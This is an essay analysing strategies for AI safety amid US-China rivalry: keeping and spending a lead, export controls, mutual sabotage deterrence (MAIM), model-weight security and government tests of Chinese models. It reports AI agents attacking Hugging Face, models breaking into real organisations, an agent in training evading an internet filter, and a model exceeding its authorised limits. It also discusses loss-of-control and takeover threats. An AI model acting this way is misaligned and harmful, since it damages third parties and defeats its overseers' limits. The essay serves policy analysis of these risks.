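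Ngo recommends work that people are more likely to see as legitimate, such as informing the public and preventing anyone from gaining too much power through AI. He also advises advocates to stop seeing it as their job to guarantee a good outcome, because that belief tempts them to control other people. A later reviewer of his essay argued that unless the electoral system changes, AI safety will divide Americans along party lines as it becomes more prominent, however cooperatively advocates behave.

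If Ngo is right, the secrecy that makes security agencies useful also makes it hard for outsiders to check the advocates who privately advise officials, and a new administration may assume that those advocates were working for the last one. Advocates can reduce that risk by saying publicly whom they advise, who pays them and what they are asking for, even when they have to keep the test results secret.

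## Keeping a lead and spending it on safety

A government that fears falling behind might accept more caution if it were comfortably ahead. In the race model, a longer lead lets the front-runner take more precautions without losing. Some people who worry about AI therefore want the United States and its allies to pull well ahead of China, then slow down when the technology becomes dangerous, even though this would give up part of the lead.

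### From entente to pacing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, the former OpenAI researcher behind "AGI realism", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic each published a version of this strategy in 2024. Put together, their ideas make four steps:

1. The United States and other democracies get ahead in frontier AI.
2. They protect the lead by keeping advanced chips and research secrets from China.
3. When AI becomes dangerous, they slow down and use the margin to make it safe.
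4. They bargain from strength, offering other countries, and eventually China, a share of the benefits in return for accepting their terms.

Aschenbrenner thought superintelligence could arrive within the decade. *The Manhattan Trap* quotes his prediction that states with it would have "complete dominance" over states without it. He complained that American laboratories guarded their research so badly that China could take it, and he expected the government to eventually run the work, much as it ran the Manhattan Project. He wanted a lead long enough that the project could give up some of it if safety research needed more time. He wanted America to offer China a deal once it was clear that America would win.

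Amodei called his coalition of democracies an "entente". It would use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and share the benefits with countries that supported it, until its adversaries were better off joining than competing. He hoped for an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union collapsed and the democracies had no serious rival. He said little about slowing down in his 2024 essay.

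Amodei (2026) supplied that step two years later in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which gives two reasons for his change of mind. AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones available then. They can learn much more from today's models, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He wants companies in democracies to agree on limits to the pace of AI development without halting training, and he hopes for some coordination with China later.

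Amodei still wants to keep the lead over China. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to stop Chinese companies from stealing or copying American models. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, adds that he thinks the lead limits how far the democracies can slow down by themselves.

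### How long the lead is

Estimates of the American lead differ partly because they measure different things. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* collects the main ones, from the research group Epoch AI and the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank.

| What the estimate measures | American lead |
|---|---|
| Average gap between the public releases of comparable models (Epoch AI) | About 7 months |
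| The same gap, allowing for models that American companies use internally before release (ChinaTalk) | About 9 months |
| The gap that the difference in computing power should produce (Institute for Progress) | About 13 months |

The third figure is the largest because Chinese companies narrow the gap by copying. The Institute for Progress estimates that the top American companies have about 16 times as much computing power for AI as the Chinese ones. It thinks that distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, erases about half of the resulting lead.

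These figures also give a rough estimate of how much slowing down would shorten the lead. A 16-fold advantage in computing power is four doublings, so if it provides a 13-month lead, each doubling adds a little over three months. American companies that gave up half of their computing power would lose about three months of their lead.

An average estimate of the lead can hide large differences between skills. In *The Race to What?*, a reply to Amodei, Bauschard (2026) asks which capabilities the United States is supposed to lead in, by how much and for how long, and why a small advantage in models should outweigh manufacturing, energy or alliances. China seems to be closest in agentic coding, where a model writes and tests software by itself. This may also be the most dangerous skill. ChinaTalk notes that it helps a model build its own successor or attack other people's computers, and that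 Chinese companies have copied most heavily in this area.

A lead of seven to nine months is less than the year or two that Amodei wants, but ChinaTalk argues that the United States could slow down considerably without being overtaken, because Chinese companies save effort by following American ones and would slow down too. They train on American outputs, adopt methods that American companies have shown to work, and buy training data a few months later at a fraction of the price. If American companies held back each new model for another six months, Chinese companies would wait six months longer for new material, and the gap might hardly change. Limits on computing power or automated research would use up more of the lead, but probably not all of it.

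However, delaying releases does not slow the work inside companies, where AI systems help to build their successors, and that work is half of Amodei's reason for alarm. The argument also depends on Chinese companies continuing to copy. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, although it expects attackers to find ways around them. If the defences hold, the lead should grow towards 13 months. But Chinese companies would then be advancing mainly by their own efforts, so a pause by American companies would use up the lead faster, at nearly a month for every month it lasted.

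### What export controls have achieved

Export controls are the American government's main tool for lengthening the lead. A company with fewer advanced chips can't run as many experiments or train models as large. Nearly all such chips are designed or made with American technology, so Washington can restrict sales by foreign companies as well as American ones. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm briefing, describes how the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, has expanded the controls "in fits and starts" since October 2022.

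Chip controls seem to have held back China's hardware more than its models. They probably account for part of the 16-fold gap in computing power, along with the greater wealth of American investors. Yet NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that Chinese companies have kept narrowing the gap in models, often at much lower cost. Scarcity may have forced them to become more efficient, but ChinaTalk doubts this is the main explanation, because companies with more chips can test more ideas and should find more efficient methods too. If copying explains more of China's progress than efficiency does, chip controls protect only part of the lead.

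Chinese companies have also found ways to use the restricted chips. Smugglers move them through Southeast Asia, and Chinese companies legally rent time on chips in data centres there. According to NDTV, by September 2026 the Trump administration had held back from harsher measures against smuggling and from sanctions on Chinese companies that copy American models on a large scale. China could cut off the rare earths it supplies for American missiles and drones. American data centres also use many Chinese components.

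American policy on chip exports has changed direction several times. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. That May, after protests from industry and allies, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule. In December it agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China. If large sales cut the American advantage in total computing power to twofold, the level Scott Alexander's sources estimate for new chips, the 13 months would shrink to about three. So far the Chinese government has prevented this by avoiding the H200 in order to build up its own chip industry.

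In November 2026 the administration tightened the controls again, with a rule meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the limits on chip shipments (BIS 2026). The rule took effect on 19 November. It requires a supplier to get a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides a significant amount of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* gives the threshold as the equivalent of about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips. DeepSeek has said that it trained V3, the model underlying R1, on 2,048 cut-down H100s, so the rule would apply to data centres big enough only for quite modest training runs.

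Data centres that already provide more than this have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government sees a high risk of smuggling, unless the customer is an American company. Officials will decide on applications case by case, so the rule is not a ban, as The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains.

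The rule may not last. BIS had told companies that renting out computing power fell outside its controls, and had supported a bill to extend its powers, apparently because it thought it needed the extra authority. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) also points to signs of a split within the government, because BIS took the unusual step of saying that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule.

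Frequent reversals make the controls less useful for bargaining, because China has little reason to make concessions for relief that the next decision might grant anyway. The strategy also uses the controls for two incompatible purposes, since the United States must keep them to preserve its lead but be willing to relax them to get a deal. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will never accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should use the threat of "throttling" to obtain a mutual deal. Amodei, by contrast, wants the democracies' lead to be "as large as possible", as quoted by NDTV.

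China's reaction to Amodei's essay supports Salib's view. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, which called the proposal an attempt to uphold Washington's "monopolistic hegemony". The newspaper presented an offer to slow down to a Chinese audience as a plan to keep China behind.

### The danger of a decisive lead

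*The Manhattan Trap* accepts, for the sake of argument, the two assumptions that make racing look necessary: that the first state to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care most about their own survival. Katzke and Futerman argue that if these assumptions are true, racing is extremely dangerous.

Nuclear states deter each other because each could strike back after an attack. A decisive advantage would have to remove that ability, so a Chinese government that saw an American project nearing success would have reason to attack the project's data centres first. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid this danger. China might not understand what superintelligence means, but then it would not be racing and the United States would not need to race either. The United States might hide the project, but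 the enormous data centres it needs would be easy to observe. Or China might believe it could still win, but then the race would be close and the leader would have no time to spare for safety.

This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to use a lead for safety work, because a lead long enough for that is also long enough to frighten the other side. A pause near the end also gives the other side more time to act. Better secrecy does not help much. If Chinese spies can steal the research, the lead disappears, and if they cannot, China has more reason to attack.

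Katzke and Futerman think a decisive advantage makes loss of control more likely, though they take no position on how likely it is in general. If AI improved gradually, other states would have time to catch up or intervene, so a decisive advantage probably requires a very sudden jump in capability. That would leave researchers the least time to adapt their methods of control. If they did keep the system under control, the few people in charge of it would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over China, so a project meant to defend democracy could make a coup much easier.

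Defenders can reply that a lead need not be decisive. Katzke and Futerman themselves say that the United States can keep a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence. Someone who wants chip controls to give American companies a few months for testing can accept nearly everything in the paper. But a few months' advantage will not let the democracies dictate terms to China, so defenders who make this reply give up much of the fourth step.

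Another reply is that China will build superintelligence if America does not. Katzke and Futerman use an example to show why this argument is persuasive. Suppose the American government thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent risk of losing control. If it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build it, which the government considers as bad as losing control. The United States would then go ahead. But if an agreement reduced the chance of China building it to less than 10 percent, holding back would be safer.

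Much therefore depends on how far each government trusts the other. In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. A state should then hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same, so even a poorly verified agreement could work. This threshold depends on the 10, which reflects their view that racing is extremely dangerous. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, each state would need to see a better than even chance that its rival would hold back.

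### Whether extra time would be enough

The physicist Max Tegmark disputes a different premise, that the leader could make superintelligence safe if it had more time. He calls the competition a suicide race, in which it doesn't matter who finishes first. He challenges AI companies to publish a plan for controlling superintelligence that meets a standard like the one for aircraft and nuclear reactors, whose makers are expected by regulators to quantify the risk of an accident. He doesn't believe that any company is keeping a good plan secret from competitors, because a company with such a plan would be far better off sharing it in case a competitor won the race. He thinks both countries should build powerful AI tools that people can reliably control, and continue to deter each other with nuclear weapons.

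Some of Tegmark's readers replied that people like Amodei may fear permanent dictatorship more than loss of control. This defence works only if people are fairly likely to keep control, because a dictator cannot rule through an AI he does not control. If there is a 30 percent chance that people keep control of superintelligence, the risk of a dictatorship based on it is at most 30 percent, while the risk of losing control is 70 percent. If the chance of keeping control is 90 percent, dictatorship could easily be the greater danger.

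Other readers thought that Tegmark's standard of proof was too high and that combining several imperfect safety methods might be enough. They also questioned his alternative, tool AI, because a capable enough tool could help someone build the superintelligence he wants to prevent.

Amodei's 2026 essay partly answers Tegmark. He does not claim to have a finished plan, but he thinks researchers can now learn from the misbehaviour of real models and that a year or two of this work would make a large difference. Nobody knows whether it would. A lead of several months would help very little if Tegmark is right that the problem is much harder than that, but if Amodei is right, even part of the time he asks for would be valuable.

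### Whether leaders slow down

A lead improves safety only if the leader uses it. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong. His company, Anthropic, used to commit in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. A new version, effective 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

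The new policy follows the idea of spending a lead on safety almost exactly, and it shows that idea's weakness. In a close race no company has a significant lead, so the policy wouldn't require any of them to stop, however dangerous their models were.

Yet that summer and autumn both Anthropic and OpenAI stopped some of their work after their models had misbehaved.

| Company | What had happened | What it stopped | For how long |
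|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI**, August | Its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached its "critical" level of danger for cyberattacks | Trial-and-error training to prepare its latest models for release, and its largest planned training run | Two weeks for the first, until 28 August for the second |
| **Anthropic**, summer | Its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests | Cybersecurity tests by outsiders, and some riskier kinds of training | Several weeks |
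| **OpenAI**, September | An agent in training had got past an internet filter and consulted an outside chatbot | Other training and testing of its most capable models, and running them with tools | Until it was confident of better safeguards, with no date given |

The Associated Press linked OpenAI's September pause to other incidents in which the company's agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI also shelved the October release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

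So companies will give up some time even in a fierce commercial race. Before September, however, they gave up little. Two weeks is about a fifteenth of a seven-month lead, and OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra six days after restarting its largest training run. All these pauses also followed incidents. The strategy works only if the leader slows down before a disaster, when the evidence may be much less clear.

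A company's pause is weak evidence about what a government would do. A company whose agents break into other firms faces lawsuits, angry customers and official investigations, and its engineers have seen the failure firsthand. A president hears about it from advisers, some of whom will also be warning him about China. But a government can make all its companies slow down together, which they cannot easily arrange themselves. Amodei says some forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support.

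So far the American government has been willing to give up very little of its lead for safety. The 30 days in Trump's testing order may barely reduce the lead over China if ChinaTalk is right about copying. Trump believed the United States was ahead but still refused the more general slowdown that Amodei wanted. An earlier American government likewise kept building missiles after learning that it led the Soviet Union.

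## Deterring a rival's dangerous AI project

Katzke and Futerman warned that China might attack an American superintelligence project, and they treated this as a reason not to start one. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang base a policy on the same danger. They argue that if each great power can wreck the other's project and makes this clear in advance, neither will try to reach superintelligence alone. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction (MAD).

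### How the threat would work

China would have a reason to stop an American attempt to build superintelligence whether the United States kept control of the AI or lost it. An American government that expects China to stop the project has less reason to start it, and the same argument applies to a Chinese project.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of responses. It starts with spying and covert interference, moves up to open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres, and ends with threats against things that have nothing to do with AI. A state climbs only as far as it needs to, and its rival can back down at any step. For this to restrain anyone, four conditions must hold:

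1. Each government can see the other's project.
2. It recognises the danger early enough to act.
3. It can disrupt the project badly enough to matter.
4. The other side's retaliation stays limited.

Deterrence doesn't require either government to trust the other, or even to care about AI safety. In the race model, more enmity means less safety, but here a government's threat is more believable the more it fears its rival. If deterrence worked, safety advocates could take the rivalry as given and still get a limit on the most dangerous projects. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, add that governments under this threat would have a reason to accept inspections they would otherwise refuse.

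### Seeing the danger in time

Hendrycks's main example of a red line is a fleet of thousands of AI systems doing AI research with no human involvement. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put superintelligence months or years after that point, which would leave rivals time to act. Some critics think superintelligence could follow within days or weeks.

*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, argues that this line comes too late and is too vague. AI systems take over research gradually, so a state can approach the line in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. AI agents already do much of the engineering behind new systems, and no government has treated this as a provocation. Drawing the line earlier, at some dangerous ability, is also difficult. A company that makes its model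 better at programming also makes it better at AI research, even if it doesn't intend to. Developers often cannot predict how good their next model will be at a particular task, and foreign spies know even less.

Spies can watch chips and data centres most easily, but these reveal little about new algorithms. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of DeepSeek's R1, which surprised senior American officials. According to the article, a government might see a rival stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud computing service and think it was pursuing superintelligence, or might miss a real attempt because the breakthrough was in the model's design. Spying also adds to the tension, since a spy who monitors a project can steal from it. And a government that expects sabotage has a motive to spread false information that makes its own project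 look weak.

These uncertainties could lead to a first strike. Each side might expect the other to attack once it thinks superintelligence is close, and so attack first. The US Air Force's mistake about Soviet missiles shows how easily a government can misjudge a rival's progress.

MIRI also argues that the hope for inspections is circular. A government is supposed to obtain inspections by threatening to punish its rival for crossing a line, but it needs those inspections to tell whether the rival has crossed it. It could threaten something else instead, such as targets unrelated to AI, but that would be closer to blackmail.

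Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that governments can reduce the danger by telling each other what they would not tolerate. They also think a vague threat can deter. American generals have suggested that they might respond with nuclear weapons to a destructive enough cyberattack on vital infrastructure. The generals have never said how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has tested the threshold.

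The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a cyberattack on a power grid is a rare and deliberate act, whereas AI companies move towards automated research every working day for profit. A vague threat gives them no obvious point at which to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that a secret project would frighten a rival in any case, but a declared policy of sabotage gives the project's owners another reason to keep it secret.

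### Stopping a project without starting a war

Frontier AI projects are fairly vulnerable at present. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the data centres are enormous and give off so much heat that companies cannot easily put them underground. Security at most companies is poor, and the supply chain for the best chips has a few fragile links. Fixing all this would take money and time that a company in a race would prefer to spend on its models.

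Damaging a project is easier than ending it. Developers who discover interference can go back to an earlier copy of their model, rebuild a data centre or train somewhere else. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear programme, probably damaged only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other, which slowed both projects but stopped neither. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, the RAND political scientist Mazarr doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

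Delay may not be enough to deter a state that believes it is competing for control of the world. Suppose a government thinks the benefit of dominance would be nine times the harm of a failed attempt. If it decides by expected value alone, it will try unless it thinks sabotage has more than a 90 percent chance of stopping it. MIRI allows that cautious leaders might give up even if sabotage were less likely to succeed, and fear of losing control of their own AI would make them more cautious.

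A state may also have little to lose by continuing its project under threat of sabotage. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) argues that the state would lose about as much by giving up the project as by having it sabotaged. To deter it, rivals would have to threaten more than the project itself, which would make war more likely.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even against a state determined to go ahead. That state would have to spend heavily on protection, and if its rivals reserved their worst threats for fully automated research, it might choose a less risky method. Another defence of the proposal counts stealing a model as disruption, because theft narrows the gap between the two sides. Theft might prevent dominance, but it doesn't address loss of control, because it would leave two governments with a dangerous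 model.

Retaliation is the other danger. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, cite the 2018 American nuclear posture review, which said the United States might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. Hendrycks and Khoja use much the same warning as evidence that vague threats work. If the warning does deter attacks, it also protects American data centres from Chinese sabotage.

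A saboteur can try to avoid retaliation by staying hidden. But attacks small enough to conceal may also have small effects, as Karl Mueller observes in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a set of five papers commissioned by the think tank RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. Hidden sabotage is therefore likely to be too weak to stop a major project. An American threat to answer sabotage in kind would not necessarily deter China either, because a state that is losing the race has less to lose and might welcome damage to both sides' projects.

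### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

The name invites a comparison with nuclear weapons, but the two kinds of deterrence work differently.

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| **What a state responds to** | An attack | A capability its rival may soon have |
| **How easily it can tell** | Missile launches are usually visible | It has to interpret uncertain intelligence |
| **What keeps the balance** | Each side can strike back even after being hit | Each side's AI projects remain open to attack |
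| **What happens if it waits** | It can still retaliate | It may lose the chance to act |

The last row matters most in a crisis. During the Cold War, a president who received an ambiguous warning could wait, because enough American missiles would survive to retaliate if the attack was real. Under MAIM, a leader who waits for better evidence may find that the rival already has superintelligence. Mazarr therefore says that MAIM "inverts the true logic" of mutual assured destruction, which kept the peace because neither side could gain by striking first.

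Hendrycks and Khoja think critics make too much of the nuclear analogy. They say MAIM does not depend on retaliation and is closer to American efforts to prevent Iran from building a bomb. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The late 1940s are a closer parallel to a contest between great powers, though they are only one case. The United States alone had the bomb until 1949 and knew that the Soviet Union wanted one, yet it did not attack the Soviet programme. It was also surprised by how quickly the programme succeeded.

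### Whether faster development would be safer

If the danger in a crisis comes from uncertainty, one response is to get through the uncertain period quickly. Sarah Kreps takes this view in one of the papers by Kreps and colleagues. She thinks the most dangerous time will be the years before AGI, when nobody knows how close a rival is or what it intends. She puts full AGI 15 to 30 years away, and moving faster would shorten that period. Once AGI existed, governments could use it to simulate crises and predict how a rival would interpret a blockade or sanctions. If rivals used compatible simulations, they would be less likely to misread each other.

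Kreps assumes that governments can see much of each other's progress, for example through published test results and estimates of computing power. She admits that a state which discloses more than its rival may put itself at a disadvantage. Her argument therefore depends at least as much on openness as on speed, and racing states have good reasons to be secretive. Her historical example is also a problem for her argument. She attributes the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962 to uncertainty, but most of them came after both superpowers had the bomb, so the arrival of the technology did not end the dangerous period.

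Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, thinks speed itself is the danger. He predicts that by the end of 2027 AI will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. That would leave little of Kreps's long uncertain period to shorten. He argues that competition already leads companies to cut corners. They once held some models back for many months, but by 2025 they were giving outside testers days or weeks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have policies that let them relax their safeguards if competitors do. Brundage also warns that a state that believes its nuclear deterrent is about to fail may feel compelled to strike first.

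James Fearon disagrees with the assumption behind that fear. He expects nuclear deterrence to survive AGI, so he thinks the first state to build it would gain only limited power to coerce another nuclear state. On this view, China would have much less reason to sabotage an American project, and the United States would have less reason to rush. Fearon worries more about AI that helps small groups make biological or chemical weapons, a danger the great powers share an interest in preventing. But Mueller stresses that leaders act on their beliefs even when those beliefs are wrong.

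Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI easy to tell apart from civilian AI, for instance by giving it distinct hardware. Companies might join to win government contracts or keep access to markets. This would resemble moving down a row in Jervis's table, because states could more easily see what they had to fear. The cartel would help less with loss of control, which could begin in a civilian laboratory.

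### Protecting projects instead of threatening them

Mazarr proposes nearly the opposite of MAIM. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so no single moment would give one state complete superiority. He wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, to keep watching each other, and to avoid falling far behind. Most of all, he wants them to protect their data centres, infrastructure and populations well enough that nobody could expect to gain by striking. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, make a similar case for riding out the transition to AGI.

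A government can do much of this alone and for its own reasons, so it fits a strategy that takes rivalry as given. But it conflicts with MAIM, which works only if projects stay vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja would see a heavily protected project as a sign that its owner was seeking dominance. Protection also does little to slow AI down. Frelinger and Mueller say their strategy does not aim to restrict the pace of progress, so it could make war less likely without much changing the risk of losing control of AI.

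MIRI would keep deterrence but draw the red line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering enough of them to train a frontier model. Other states could monitor both more easily than they could monitor research. But countries would have to give up some of the benefits of advanced AI, and a government that thinks it is winning would be reluctant to do that.

### Adding more states and joint control

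One advocate of international control would extend MAIM beyond the two great powers. An international organisation would hold most of the world's frontier computing power in a few secure facilities and develop AI there. The organisation and every member state would be able to monitor the work and halt it, usually through shared off-switches but in extreme cases by acting alone. Giving each state this power is meant to keep the organisation from becoming tyrannical. France, Britain and the European Union could start by forming an open coalition and announcing, in deliberately vague terms, when they might intervene against projects outside it.

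Concentrating the chips would make dangerous work much easier to detect. But the more states that can intervene, the more likely it is that one will do so by mistake. If each had an independent 2 percent chance a year of intervening because of a false alarm, the chance that at least one would do so in a given year would be about 4 percent with two states and 18 percent with ten. The plan also requires far more of the great powers than MAIM does, since they would have to hand over the technology they are competing for. Trump has refused even to develop AI jointly with China. Leicht's doubts about whether other countries can dictate American AI policy apply more strongly to a threat of sabotage.

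### Whether any government has adopted the idea

No government is known to have adopted MAIM as its doctrine. Wildeford and Delaney wrote in 2025 that nations did not yet operate by its principles, and Hendrycks and Khoja conceded that September that most people did not yet see building superintelligence as a grave provocation. Mazarr later found that neither the American nor the Chinese government seemed to be thinking in these terms. Intelligence agencies may have secretly prepared for sabotage, but those preparations cannot deter a rival that doesn't know about them.

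American chip controls are the closest thing to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) in public policy, because they deliberately hold back a rival's AI projects. But MAIM is supposed to restrain whoever is ahead, and the United States is using chip controls to restrain a country that is behind it.

MAIM can work only if both governments believe that superintelligence could determine who dominates the world. As far as outsiders can tell, China's leaders do not believe this yet. An advocate who convinced them would make China's threats more credible, but would also give China a reason to race. Mueller advises the leading state not to exaggerate the military power of AGI, especially to a nervous rival. He also finds it remarkable that so many people who predict breathtaking technological change assume that US-China relations will stay the same, and he thinks national strategy should not be based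 on that assumption.

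## Safety measures that states want for their own reasons

Deterrence depends on how a rival government reacts. But a state can take many other steps without its rival's cooperation, such as guarding its AI models, testing foreign ones and repairing its own software. The case for taking rivalry as given works only if enough of these steps would also make AI safer.

Governments and safety advocates agree more about some dangers than others. Any government wants to keep its secrets from spies and dangerous weapons from terrorists, whatever its leaders think about superintelligence. It will do much less to prevent loss of control of AI unless its leaders believe this could happen.

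### Protecting models from theft

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns in training. A thief who copies them can run the model on his own chips, without the developer's filters or monitoring. The terms usually used to describe weight security come from a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. According to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by a co-author's company, the report identifies 38 kinds of attack and defines five levels of security. *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, says that a company at level 1 can keep out amateurs and one at level 3 can cope with criminal gangs or disloyal employees. At level 5, a company could plausibly hold off a leading intelligence agency that had made the theft a top priority.

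Governments have an obvious motive to secure AI, because it is becoming part of their economies and armed forces. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* calls for a national effort to reach the highest security level, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) offers a first set of requirements. Companies do not publish the security levels they have reached, so outsiders cannot easily judge their progress.

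The main accusations of 2026 concern distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs and doesn't require access to its weights. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party reported in November that major Chinese developers had copied American models in this way. Several leading Chinese companies deny that their progress comes from such copying, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Better security for the weights would not have prevented the copying, because the copiers posed as customers.

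Methods are even harder to protect. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of them.

| What a rival might copy | How it could get it | How a company can protect it |
|---|---|---|
| **Weights** | Breaking into computers or recruiting an employee | Keeping few copies, in well-guarded data centres |
| **Outputs** | Opening accounts and asking many questions | Checking customers and hiding the model's reasoning |
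| **Methods** | Hiring staff, reading documents or listening to conversations | Limiting who knows what |

### What better security would change

Suppose the leading American companies went from level 3 to level 5. Chinese intelligence could no longer steal a finished model, so Chinese companies would have to train their own with fewer chips. In the race model, with enmity at 0.8, increasing the American lead from 0.2 to 0.3 would let the leader raise its safety from 0.25 to 0.375. Even if the change alarmed the Chinese government enough to raise enmity to its maximum of 1, safety would be 0.3, still above the original 0.25.

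The security measures that governments want because of spies would also make it harder for criminals and terrorists to get a powerful model without its safeguards. They might reduce the risk of losing control of an AI system too, because the barriers that stop a thief from copying the weights out of a data centre also obstruct a system that tries to copy itself.

However, in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post on the blog of the forecasting group AI Futures, Marsh is unsure whether level 5 security would be good overall. A company that expects China to steal its next model has less reason to hurry to build it, and better security would remove this reason to go slower. Marsh also remarks that "bad security is kind of like transparency", because a rival with spies inside a company can see what the company is doing. Without spies, the Chinese government might not know whether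 an American company had automated its research, and might assume the worst.

The American public could know less too. Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* explains that neither American nor Chinese law generally requires companies to tell the public when their AI agents cause a serious security incident. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their incidents in 2026 anyway. A company working under military-style secrecy might not be free to do the same, and would probably let fewer outside researchers examine its models. The race model leaves this out because it assumes that the leader takes every precaution its lead gives it time for. A company that nobody could inspect might instead use its longer lead to get even further ahead.

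Much of this harm comes from hiding methods and results, which a company doesn't have to do to protect its weights. It can still admit outside testers, report incidents and publish what its models can do. But protecting methods as strictly as weights would mean controlling what employees say and to whom, which would also discourage whistleblowers. An advocate can therefore support strict protection for weights while opposing similar secrecy about research. She should be warier of level 5 if a government combines it with classified research and no outside testing.

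### Testing a rival's models

In its AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the former American AI safety institute, to evaluate Chinese models. The government wanted to know how far China lagged behind the United States and whether Chinese products endangered American users.

| Chinese model | Date | American comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
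| **DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1** | September 2025 | Four models, 19 benchmarks | The best American model solved over 20 percent more software and cyber tasks |
| **DeepSeek V4 Pro** | May 2026 | Nine benchmarks in five fields | About 8 months behind |
| **Z.ai's GLM-5.2** | July 2026 | Benchmarks in mathematics, science, software and cyberattack, plus tests of safeguards | About 6 months behind overall and 4 in cyberattack |
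| **Moonshot's Kimi K3**, tested with Britain | July 2026 | Writing attack code and attacking a simulated company network | Reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models |

To express the gap in months, CAISI uses a method from school testing, with models as students and tasks as exam questions. It estimates a capability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task. The probability that a model solves a task is 1/(1 + exp(δ − θ)), so a model whose capability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI then looks for the date when American models first reached the Chinese model's capability. In CAISI's (2026) evaluation of V4 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 Pro scored 800, on a scale where 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. On a task that V4 Pro would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time.

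V4 Pro is only about two months behind, according to DeepSeek's own figures. CAISI included some tests that nobody outside had seen, so that developers could not train their models on the answers, and it chose its benchmarks before it saw the results. It also published findings unfavorable to American companies, including that V4 Pro cost less than the comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. The 2025 evaluation had found one American model cheaper than DeepSeek's best.

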